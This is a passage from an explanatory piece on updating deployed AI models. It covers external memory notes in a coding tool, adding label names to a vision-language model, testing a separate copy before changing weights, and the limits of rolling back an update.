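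| Permanent weight change | The model in use | Restore an earlier version | Later updates disappear too |

External memory is already in use. OpenAI's 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra describes an experimental feature of Codex, the company's coding tool, that lets the model keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier messages and results. Previously, Codex summarised its work whenever the context window filled up, and a summary could leave out why an earlier fix had failed. The new feature doesn't change the model's weights, so a user could correct a false note without retraining anything. However, the notes record the model's own work, and no novelty detector selects what goes into them.

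Similarly, a designer can add "leopard" to the list of names a vision-language model uses to label images, and delete it later. Adding the name works only if the model already represents leopards well enough to recognise them. Otherwise, the system has to store examples or change its weights.

Before changing the weights of the model in use, designers can train a separate copy and run it on the same photographs without acting on the copy's answers. They can test both models on stored images of old species to check whether the copy has forgotten any. Someone still has to look at the photographs in the new class to find out whether it is real.

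People can also reverse an update only if they notice the mistake, which is another reason to check some of the accepted photographs. They need a record of which photographs went into each update. If they restore the old model but leave the mislabelled leopards in its training data, the model will learn the same mistake at the next update. Restoring a model also does not undo actions it has already taken, such as cancelling a flight.
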